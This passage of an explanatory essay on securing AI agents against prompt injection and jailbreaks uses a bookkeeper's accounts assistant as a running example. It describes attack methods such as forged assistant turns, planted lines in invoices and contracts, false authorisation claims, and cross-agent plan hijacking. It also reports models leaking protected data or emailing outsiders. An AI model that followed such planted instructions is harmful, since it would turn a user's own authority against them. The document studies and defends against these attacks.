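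Wolf and colleagues' formula, log(1/α)/β, suggests why the series of invented exchanges may need to be long. Each exchange might be much weaker evidence than a sentence in Wolf and colleagues' prompts, which would make β smaller. In a made-up example where log(1/α) is 20 and β is 0.1 instead of 5, the formula gives 200 exchanges instead of four. At 100 tokens each, they would fill 20,000 tokens, far more than GPT-3 could read at once but well within the limits of many current models. Real models may not satisfy the theory's assumptions.

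The form of the examples can matter as well as their number. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, picked up bad behaviour from an assistant's earlier answers but hardly at all from documents.

Faking earlier exchanges in which the assistant complied is clearly a jailbreak when the user is the attacker and the rule is a ban on content. It is not a prompt injection by Willison's definition, because it would work even without a developer's prompt to combine with. Ye and colleagues do count such attacks as prompt injection, and cite a 2024 paper by Anil and colleagues as the example. Their definition would no longer apply if the user openly presented the exchanges as fiction, without imitating the assistant's turns.

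This case also shows that the word "authority" is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives assistant messages no authority, so under its rules someone who forges one usurps none. Ye and colleagues use the word less formally. A model learns to treat text with an assistant label as its own output, to be trusted and continued, and it can extend that trust to forged text. Many-shot jailbreaking counts as a prompt injection only if authority includes this trust as well as official rank.

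### A pasted document

The bookkeeper pastes a supplier's contract into the chat and asks the assistant to summarise it. She hasn't noticed a line near the end that tells the assistant to forward her recent emails to the supplier. The line is part of her message, so it has a user label.

The bookkeeper is the user but not the attacker. The line would make the agent use her authority to do more than she asked, so this is a prompt injection even though she entered all the text herself. It also meets Willison's condition, because she combined trusted and untrusted text. The software can't mark the contract as untrusted, because it has no record of where her words end and the supplier's begin.

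The terms "direct" and "indirect" don't fit this case well. In Respan's account of the 2026 OWASP edition, an injection is direct if a user, or someone with the user's access, supplies the input. It is indirect if the model takes in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. The bookkeeper supplied the contract but didn't write it, and she may have seen the page without reading that line.

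OWASP's 2025 entry includes a case with no obvious attacker. A company puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know this uses a language model to improve their résumé, and the instruction exposes their use of AI. OWASP calls this an unintentional injection, which is accurate for the applicant, but the company intended to affect any model that read the job description. If the company also hid the instruction, it secretly made the applicant's assistant work against them, which is an attack even if the company had a fair reason for wanting to identify AI-written applications.

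### Safety training removed by fine-tuning

Someone who wants forbidden answers can also fine-tune a model until it stops refusing, as Qi and colleagues did with ten examples. The attacker and the ban are the same as in an ordinary jailbreak, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model then answers plain requests with nothing unusual in its context.

People sometimes call a model "jailbroken" when fine-tuning has circumvented its safeguards, but this attack changes the model's weights, whereas a jailbreak is an input. NIST's diagram lists fine-tuning circumvention separately from jailbreaking, though both have the goal of misuse. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 edition includes it under data and model poisoning. Willison defines jailbreaking as attacks that try to subvert a model's built-in safety filters, which could be read to include fine-tuning, although his purpose was to separate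 jailbreaking from prompt injection.

### Content and authorisation

We can sort all these cases by whether the content is harmful and whether the request is authorised. Harmful content here means content the provider forbids no matter who asks. A request is authorised if it comes from a principal entitled to set that kind of task, even if the provider forbids the content.

| | Authorised request | Unauthorised request |
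|---|---|---|
| Harmless content | Ordinary use, such as the bookkeeper asking the assistant to email a bank statement to the firm's accountant | The planted line on the invoice; the false price; the line in the pasted contract; the web page that makes an agent upload a file |
| Harmful content | A user seeking poison instructions; many-shot jailbreaking; a plain request to a model whose safety training the user has removed by fine-tuning | The web page that makes an assistant write poison instructions |

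The table sorts attacks by result rather than method, so fine-tuning shares a cell with two kinds of jailbreak. A small change to the planted text can move a case to a different cell. If the line in the contract asked for poison instructions instead of the bookkeeper's emails, the case would belong in the bottom right cell, and a filter for harmful content could detect it.

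## Why safety filters often miss an injected action

A filter for harmful content could stop a web page from making an assistant write poison instructions, but it has much less harmful content to detect when an invoice contains a request for a bank statement. Developers use two main kinds of safety filter. One is trained refusal, in which the model learns during fine-tuning to decline certain requests. The other is a separate classifier that reads the request, the model's response or both, and blocks text it scores as harmful. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes one such classifier, WildGuard, which checks whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. None of these checks depends on who made the request.

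### The argument from identical actions

Imagine two versions of the same Monday. In one, the firm has a new accountant, and the bookkeeper asks the assistant to email the latest bank statement to an address it has never used before. In the other, the address belongs to a thief, and the request comes from the small type on an invoice. The assistant's call to the email tool is the same in both versions, down to the last character. This creates a problem for any filter that checks the call:

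1. A safety filter judges whether content is harmful.
2. Sending the statement is harmless if the bookkeeper asked for it and theft if the invoice did.
3. The action is identical in both cases.
4. A filter that sees only the action must therefore treat both cases alike, and so it must be wrong in one of them.

Making the filter's decisions partly random doesn't help. If it blocks this call with probability q, it wrongly blocks the bookkeeper's email with probability q and lets the theft through with probability 1 − q. These error rates always add up to one, so training that lowers one raises the other. Developers have good reason to keep q low, because an accounts assistant that often refused to send attachments would be useless. But a low q lets most thefts through.

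Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a similar result for everything an agent knows when it decides, including its memory and the results of any checks. If two situations look the same to the agent and the action is right in only one, any policy must take the action with the same probability in both. More information can help a filter only if it differs between the two situations. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how often such pairs occur, which depends on what the agent can verify.

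An unauthorised action can look ordinary. In a small experiment in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked five DeepSeek and Claude models to draft a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income and occupation were in the context. In most sessions, a planted memo claimed that the offer required these details. In 90 sessions, the models also had a privacy rule, which ranged from a general instruction to minimise data to an explicit ban that took priority over such memos. The models put at least one protected detail into the tool call in 40 of those 90 sessions, including 8 of the 30 with the strictest rule.

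The agent was allowed to read the details and to make the call, so checking either permission separately would have revealed nothing wrong. The text the models wrote alongside their calls was not a reliable warning either. The two DeepSeek models tried to leak details in 26 of their 48 sessions, but never mentioned the ban alongside a reason for breaking it. The researchers captured the calls before anything was sent, so the experiment measured attempted disclosures.

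### When the injected request is itself harmful

Some planted text asks for things that a safety filter should block no matter who asks, such as malware or instructions for making poison. Refusals can also stop less obvious attacks, such as data theft. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company has seen developed against ChatGPT try to get the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. In most of the cases that the company knows of, the attack fails because safety training makes the agent refuse.

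The argument from identical actions is limited because a model that refuses has usually seen the web page or email as well as the action, so it can recognise that the request came from a stranger. Its safety training may also include examples of injection, in which case the refusal depends on more than harmful content. But OpenAI can count only the attempts it knows about, which leaves out successful attacks that nobody notices.

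Attackers can also choose requests that look ordinary. OpenAI describes an injection, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that was written as routine office correspondence about a reorganisation. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research into the day's emails. An attacker who wants money doesn't need to request malware if changing a payment would work.

### A filter that also sees the task

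A filter could compare the action with what the user asked for. If the bookkeeper asked only for the day's invoices to be processed, emailing a bank statement to a stranger doesn't fit the task. This comparison distinguishes the two Mondays, because she asked for the statement on only one of them.

AlignmentCheck is a monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's request. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested it on recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen hijacked run a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AlignmentCheck reached 0.930, while detectors that the researchers had trained on a different benchmark reached only 0.47 to 0.52.

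However, the tests with forged records showed that this comparison rarely catches a false detail in a task the user did ask for. It also becomes less useful as the request becomes less specific. If the user says "deal with my mail", sending a statement to someone who emails to ask for it could be part of the job.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by sorting AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. In the first, the request specifies both the action and its details, such as changing an address to a stated one. In the second, the request specifies the action but leaves details to a document, such as paying the bill in a particular file. In the third, the request leaves the action itself to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list. Processing invoices belongs in the second group, and dealing with the mail in the third.

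With no added defence, a standard planted instruction succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of the most open-ended cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 83.3%, 54.6% and 36.2%. These are older or smaller models, and the groups may differ in other ways, such as what the attacker wants. But the pattern also held for attacks adapted to the defence. Against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections, these attacks succeeded in 54.2% of the most open-ended cases and 17.3% of the fully specified ones.

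Consistent with this, OpenAI advises users to give agents explicit instructions rather than broad requests to, for example, review emails and take whatever action is needed (The Decoder, *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*). But people use agents partly to avoid spelling out every step. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, objects that leaving such security decisions to users places an unfair burden on almost anyone.

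A user can keep a request broad if they say what is off limits. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents an email thread with one request that the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. When the user stated no limit, GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The bookkeeper could make "deal with my mail" safer by adding that bank statements must not leave the firm without her approval.

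A model can also see the task and still misjudge it. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, the user asked an assistant only to summarise emails, some of which asked for a reply. The assistant should have sent nothing, but Llama 3.3 70B replied about half the time. SecAlign 70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, replied in 85% to 88% of cases. The researchers suggest that its training may have taught it to resist familiar attack patterns, which these polite business emails didn't contain.

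False claims of permission are even harder for a filter to catch. Emails that claimed the user's authorisation got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a reply in 0.67% of 150 scenarios. When an automated attacker could keep revising the emails, it eventually succeeded in 96.7%. A task-aware filter needs some way to check such claims, because treating them all as false would also block genuine approvals that arrive by email.

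### Detectors for planted instructions

An injection detector can work even when the injected action is identical to a legitimate one, because it checks the invoice for planted instructions before the agent reads it. It looks for these instructions whether or not the requested action is harmful. The detector is usually a small classifier that scores each document or tool result, and the software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. The invoice that asks for a bank statement would score high, while the bookkeeper's own request never goes through the detector.

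Many developers like prompt injection detectors because they require no change to the model. But a detector has to distinguish attacks from the many ordinary instructions in business documents. An invoice, for example, can contain instructions to pay within 30 days, quote a reference number and use a particular account. If the detector flags every such instruction, the assistant can't pay legitimate invoices.

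The detector also has little to find when an attack relies on a false claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other didn't. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard distinguished them with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, close to guessing. Neither version receives the user's request as input, so neither could have checked the claim.

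### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 document in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and the detector catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. In a million documents, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
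| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general, if π is the share of documents that are planted, t the share of planted documents the detector catches and f the share of harmless ones it flags, the proportion of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This proportion is the detector's precision. Raising t from 99% to 100% would barely change it, because the false alarms come from the huge number of harmless documents. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of its current value.

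If the accounts assistant reads 200 documents a day, the detector raises about two false alarms daily, while a planted document arrives about once every 50 days. If the software silently drops whatever the detector flags, about two harmless documents disappear each day, and some suppliers don't get paid. If it asks the bookkeeper to check, she reads about a hundred harmless documents for every planted one. She may start approving flagged documents without reading them, including the planted one. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists the same kinds of problem: interrupted work, reduced trust in the safeguard and extra expense.

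Long documents are more likely to cause false alarms if the detector checks them in overlapping sections and flags the whole document when any section looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 such sections. If each section has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that the document is wrongly flagged is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰², or about 98%.

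An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. In the example, an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, so a firm could use the detector to select documents for a slower and more expensive check. The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on the assumed attack rate. If 1 document in 100 were planted, as might happen during a campaign against the firm, half the alarms would be real.

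Tests can hide the problem because attacks are far more common in them than in ordinary work. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of detectors that use records of tool calls to identify hijacked agents. Where the test data mixed attacks with normal runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. In their own tests, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 0.076 at an attack rate of 2%, which means about 12 false alerts for each true one.

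AlignmentCheck had a precision of 0.096 at the same attack rate when it ran on an open Llama model, even though its input included the user's task. If only 1 run in 10,000 were hijacked, the formula implies that about 1 alert in 2,000 would be real. Abbasi and colleagues ran the monitor after each task had finished and without the other parts of the product, so the figures for a live system may differ.

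### How well current detectors do

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the tool outputs that agents read. He replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running any model, so he knew that the original outputs contained no attacks. He then planted text in the outputs and compared the detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless outputs. The table gives results for six detectors and shows how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks each would stop at its default threshold.

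| Detector | Ordinary tasks stopped | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

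Across all 15 detectors, a high rank on one benchmark poorly predicted rank on another. PIGuard had the best BIPIA scores, but it missed almost every AgentDojo attack and would have stopped more than half of ordinary tasks. It gave its maximum score to a tool's message confirming a password change.

PIGuard's training data helps explain its results. The data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but none of the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of outputs containing a new attack. Recognising the kind of document around an attack seems to have mattered more than recognising the attack itself. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results, did best on both agent benchmarks,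 even though Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks' attacks.

Horizon-Labs shows that detectors have improved but still face the base-rate problem. On τ-bench, it caught every attack with a 1% false-alarm rate, much like the detector in the invented example. If 1 output in 10,000 were planted, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. On AgentDojo, it raised no false alarms at its default threshold, but the test had only 339 harmless outputs. A detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.9% would still raise none in a test that size about one time in twenty.

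Liu also gave two general models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request along with each tool result. At the same false-alarm rate, they caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than Horizon-Labs caught without the request. Larger models might do better. Nearly all the detectors did poorly on injections that asked for a harmless, unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these on BIPIA, but the next best detector caught 39%.

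False alarms are also concentrated in certain kinds of text. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an almost perfect score on familiar test data blocked about a third of the harmless, security-related public texts they tested. They chose these texts to be difficult, so the figure doesn't predict an ordinary firm's false-alarm rate. Training on more harmless text that resembled attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on examples the researchers constructed, but not on the public texts.

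How many false alarms a company can accept depends on how it handles them. *PromptShield* (2025) suggests that no model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. A firm that reviews a few sensitive documents by hand might tolerate that rate, but it would be too high for an assistant that handles thousands of emails a day.

### Attacks adapted to a filter

Most detector scores come from tests on fixed attacks, but an attacker can use different ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that attacks adapted to 12 published defences succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them.

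The attackers in those tests may have had more knowledge, computing power or human help than most criminals do. Ma and colleagues therefore tested ten defences with an automated attacker that had a small budget and learned only whether its attempts had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Another filter, DataFilter, let through 12.6% of the fixed attacks and 33.4% of the adapted ones. Results were better with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where PIGuard let through 4.6% of the adapted attacks.

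These rates are well below 90%, so filters can still make an attack harder for someone with limited resources. But PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also removed text the agents needed, so the agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested nine defences on 60 open-ended tasks. Several gave little protection, and most of the others blocked too much legitimate work.

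Other 2026 results are more encouraging. CounterSteer, the defence that changes a model's activations, kept much of its effect against an adaptive attacker, and Ma and colleagues found that some defences that restrict the agent's actions held up much better than filters. Liu tested Horizon-Labs and the other new detectors only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because a motivated attacker will look for the 1% that get through. His argument is strongest when a filter is the only barrier and a single successful attack does serious damage. Such a filter still stops most careless attacks, and a provider that sees many users' traffic can quickly block an attack pattern once it finds one. Willison welcomes OpenAI's plans to do this, although it doesn't protect the first victims of a new pattern.

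David C warns developers against using lists of known bad phrases to block attacks, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. OpenAI says more sophisticated filters also have limits, because recognising a fully developed attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### Does jailbreak resistance predict injection resistance?

A company might hope that a model that resists jailbreaks will also resist prompt injection, and there are reasons to expect some connection. Forged reasoning can make either attack succeed, so training a model to recognise it could help against both. A developer that invests heavily in safety may also work on both.

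The forged-reasoning experiments by Ye and colleagues show that better resistance to jailbreaks does not always come with better resistance to injections. The GPT-5 models resisted the jailbreaks much better than o4-mini did, but they had no similar advantage against the injections. All six models tested came from OpenAI, so the sample is too narrow to establish a general rule.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested several open models on both kinds of attack. Models with stronger safety training often resisted, but sometimes by refusing more requests or failing without an explanation. This could make resistance to injection and resistance to jailbreaking look more closely related than they are. An accounts assistant that does nothing would pass tests of both but wouldn't pay any invoices, so a fair comparison also has to measure how well models do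 ordinary work.

A jailbreak score may also change with the model's context. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the harmful request and the jailbreak the same but varied the persona set by the context. It concludes that a single score from the model's default state can be incomplete. An agent's context, full of tool descriptions and retrieved documents, may be further from that default state than a short chat is.

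Some researchers already test filters separately on injected instructions and on harmful user requests. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a filter that checks an agent's actions before they run. The paper uses the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks for injected instructions, and AgentHarm for users who openly ask an agent to commit fraud, cybercrime or harassment.

The available data don't establish whether resistance to jailbreaking predicts resistance to prompt injection. Finding out would require testing a larger set of models from different developers against new attacks of both kinds, with the same tools and settings. With only six models, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.9 to meet the usual standard for ruling out chance. Until then, a good jailbreak score is weak evidence that a model can safely read untrusted documents, such as an invoice from a stranger.

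## Limiting what a misled agent can do

A filter has to recognise a bad document or a bad action. Developers can instead assume that some planted text will get past every filter, and build the software so that a misled model can do little harm. The accounts assistant could then be misled by the small type on the invoice and still have no way to send out the bank statement. Programmers dealt with the confused deputy similarly, by checking what each employee was allowed to do instead of trying to spot dishonest employees.

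### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that can access private data, read text an attacker could have written, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft. The accounts assistant has all three, because it fetches bank statements, reads strangers' invoices and sends email.

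Companies that fixed such flaws in their products usually did so by blocking the ways data could be sent out, according to Willison. This can be hard, because an agent that can load an image from the web, or show the user a link to click, can put stolen data in the web address. Users can also create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting tools from different makers, which no single maker can prevent. One tool for the code-hosting site GitHub had the whole combination on its own, because it could read comments that anyone can write, open private projects and publish proposed changes.

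The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker can divert a £480 payment with a forged account number without learning any secret or receiving any message.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

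- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by making a payment or deleting a file. An agent that needs all three properties within a single context should not run unsupervised. Meta suggests requiring human approval or another reliable check.

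The accounts assistant has all three properties. The bookkeeper approves its payments, but it can send email without asking her, and the planted line relies on this. To follow the rule, the software company could require her approval for each email or let the assistant write only to trusted recipients. The company could instead remove a different property by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't read invoices from new suppliers.

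Willison called the rule the best practical advice available but objected that Meta's original diagram marked an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe" if it had no access to sensitive systems or private data. He pointed out that such an agent can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters for the user's security, so an agent without such access could change things only in places like an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

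The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply because developers must now decide which systems matter. They may consider a shared calendar harmless, for example, even though someone could use it to send staff to a fake meeting.

### Dropping an agent's privileges

A stricter principle comes from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C recommends to developers. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If the context contains text from several people, the agent keeps only the privileges they all have:

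allowed(context) = allowed(person 1) ∩ allowed(person 2) ∩ … ∩ allowed(person n)

The bookkeeper is allowed to read bank statements, prepare payments and send email from the firm's account. A supplier isn't allowed to do any of these, so the assistant would lose all three permissions as soon as it opened a supplier's invoice. The planted line would then be harmless, but the assistant couldn't pay anyone.

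The principle is workable if one model reads the invoice and a separate model controls the tools. Willison proposed this division in 2023 and called it the dual LLM (large language model) pattern.

### CaMeL and the invoice

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's parts as a planning model, a reading model without tools, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan. The accounts assistant could use these parts as follows.

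1. The planning model receives the bookkeeper's request and the tool descriptions, but nothing from the mailbox. It writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python:

```
for message in todays_mail():
    invoice = reader(message, "supplier, number, total, account")
    supplier = look_up_supplier(invoice.supplier)
    if invoice.account == supplier.account:
        prepare_payment(supplier.account, invoice.total)
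    else:
        tell_bookkeeper(invoice.number)
```

2. The interpreter runs the program. It opens the mail and stores the text in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. The reading model takes the four requested details from the invoice. The small type may mislead it, but it can only return values for those details.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
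5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The software company might, for example, allow payments only to account numbers from the supplier register.

The request for the bank statement fails because the program contains no step that emails one, and the reading model can't add a step. A false account number can affect which branch of the program runs, and here it would lead to a message to the bookkeeper. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this effect branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and note that untrusted text can trigger only branches already in the plan.

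The labels protect against a different mistake, in which the planning model writes a program that pays whatever account is listed on the invoice. The program would take the actions the bookkeeper wanted, in the right order, but send the money to the attacker. The policy in the last step would block that payment.

### How labels combine

Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control, and security researchers have used it since the 1970s. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how the labels work. A value derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If z is derived from x and y, only people who may read both x and y may read z:

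readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the bookkeeper and the accountant may read both the bank statement and the invoice, but the supplier may read only the invoice. If the assistant drafts a message using both documents, only the bookkeeper and the accountant may read the draft, so the interpreter won't send it to the supplier.

Kolluri and colleagues use two main policies. A "trusted action" policy allows a call only if the decision to make it, and any argument that needs to be trusted, came from trusted data. A "permitted flow" policy allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. A call to a tool that sends data out must satisfy at least one of them.

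These policies can distinguish two calls that look identical to a filter. When the bookkeeper asks the assistant to email the statement to her new accountant, the decision to send it and the address both come from her, so the call satisfies the trusted-action policy. If the address comes from an invoice instead, the call fails both policies.

The tracking can still miss some information. For example, a program might set a public variable to "no", then change it to "yes" if the firm's balance exceeds £10,000. Otherwise, the change never runs and the variable keeps its public label, so anyone who sees "no" learns that the balance is £10,000 or less. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) identifies this kind of gap in CaMeL, and argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system, gives a sound guarantee for agents that generate arbitrary code.

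### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task completion with five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. Each agent ran CaMeL without any security policies, so the results mainly reflect the effect of fixing the plan in advance. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

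This is difficult partly because CaMeL's planning model has to write code for data it has not seen. An ordinary agent can read a supplier record and work out which field holds the account number, but CaMeL's planner needs to know this beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output to get reasonable results.

Policies further reduce the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes. In the tests with forged records, CaMeL's strict setting cut that share by more than half, although those tests differed from AssetOpsBench in other ways too.

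Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to systems like CaMeL. The unprotected agent in a benchmark acts without asking anyone, but many real products ask the user to approve every consequential action. On the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent that had to ask for these approvals, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, completed 24.3% of tasks without needing one. Adding labels and policies raised this to 35.5%, because the agent had to ask only about calls that failed a check. Information-flow control can therefore save work for a firm that would have reviewed every action, though it is a drawback for one that would otherwise let its agent act freely.

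### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked a main agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on the chat service Slack. The main agent got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction for whoever read it to also email the data to an outside address.

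The first two agents kept to their plans. But the main agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The planning model wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any group of agents connected this way, at least one user request allows untrusted text to change the plan.

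The multi-CaMeL defence splits each request into instructions, which the next agent's planner reads, and data, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instructions that depend on a tool's output. The defence was tested on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model and setting.

| Model | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
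| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL in individual agents exploited the gap between agents. The table also shows that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so a developer using a recent model might doubt that CaMeL is worth its drawbacks. But these attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed. CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on how an attacker words the text.

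### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to separate untrusted text from an agent's actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern limits what an agent can do.

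| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice of a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
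| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, which reads the untrusted text | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The step that ran before the removal |

One example is an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If a single model reads all the files, instructions in a malicious file can make it send other documents elsewhere. In the map-reduce version, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but an attacker could also get a file included by submitting a real invoice.

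A restricted answer protects the agent only if it is too limited to carry an instruction. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing outside documentation to a strict format that limits names to 30 characters. Willison wonders whether even that is safe, because an attacker might fit a harmful command into 30 characters.

Most of the patterns also assume that the user's message is trustworthy. If the bookkeeper pastes in a supplier's contract that contains a planted line, CaMeL's planning model will treat the line as part of her request.

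### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL can't carry out a request such as "do everything on the to-do list in this email" without help, because the planning model would have to read the email to know what to do. Attacks also succeeded most often on this kind of request.

FIDES lets the planning model open a variable and read the untrusted text, but from then on the context counts as untrusted, and the agent needs approval for consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues built a successor called Prudentia, in which the planner has access to the policies and tries to avoid opening variables unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which makes the text trusted. If an email contained a to-do list with ten items, the user would endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

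They compared four designs on AgentDojo, using o3-mini and allowing every agent to ask for help.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). These runs contained no attacks. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones.

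In attacks on WASP, a benchmark of browser agents, planted text diverted the unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. It never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. However, the user's task was only to post a comment or upvote a post, so Prudentia never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues designed, is more flexible because the main agent can use the results of tool calls to decide its next step. A separate worker agent handles each call and returns values in a fixed format. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time on AgentDojo and 4.25% on another benchmark, ASB, and the defence didn't reduce the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo. But a misled worker's values still enter the main agent's context, so AgentSys can't offer the same guarantee as a plan written in advance.

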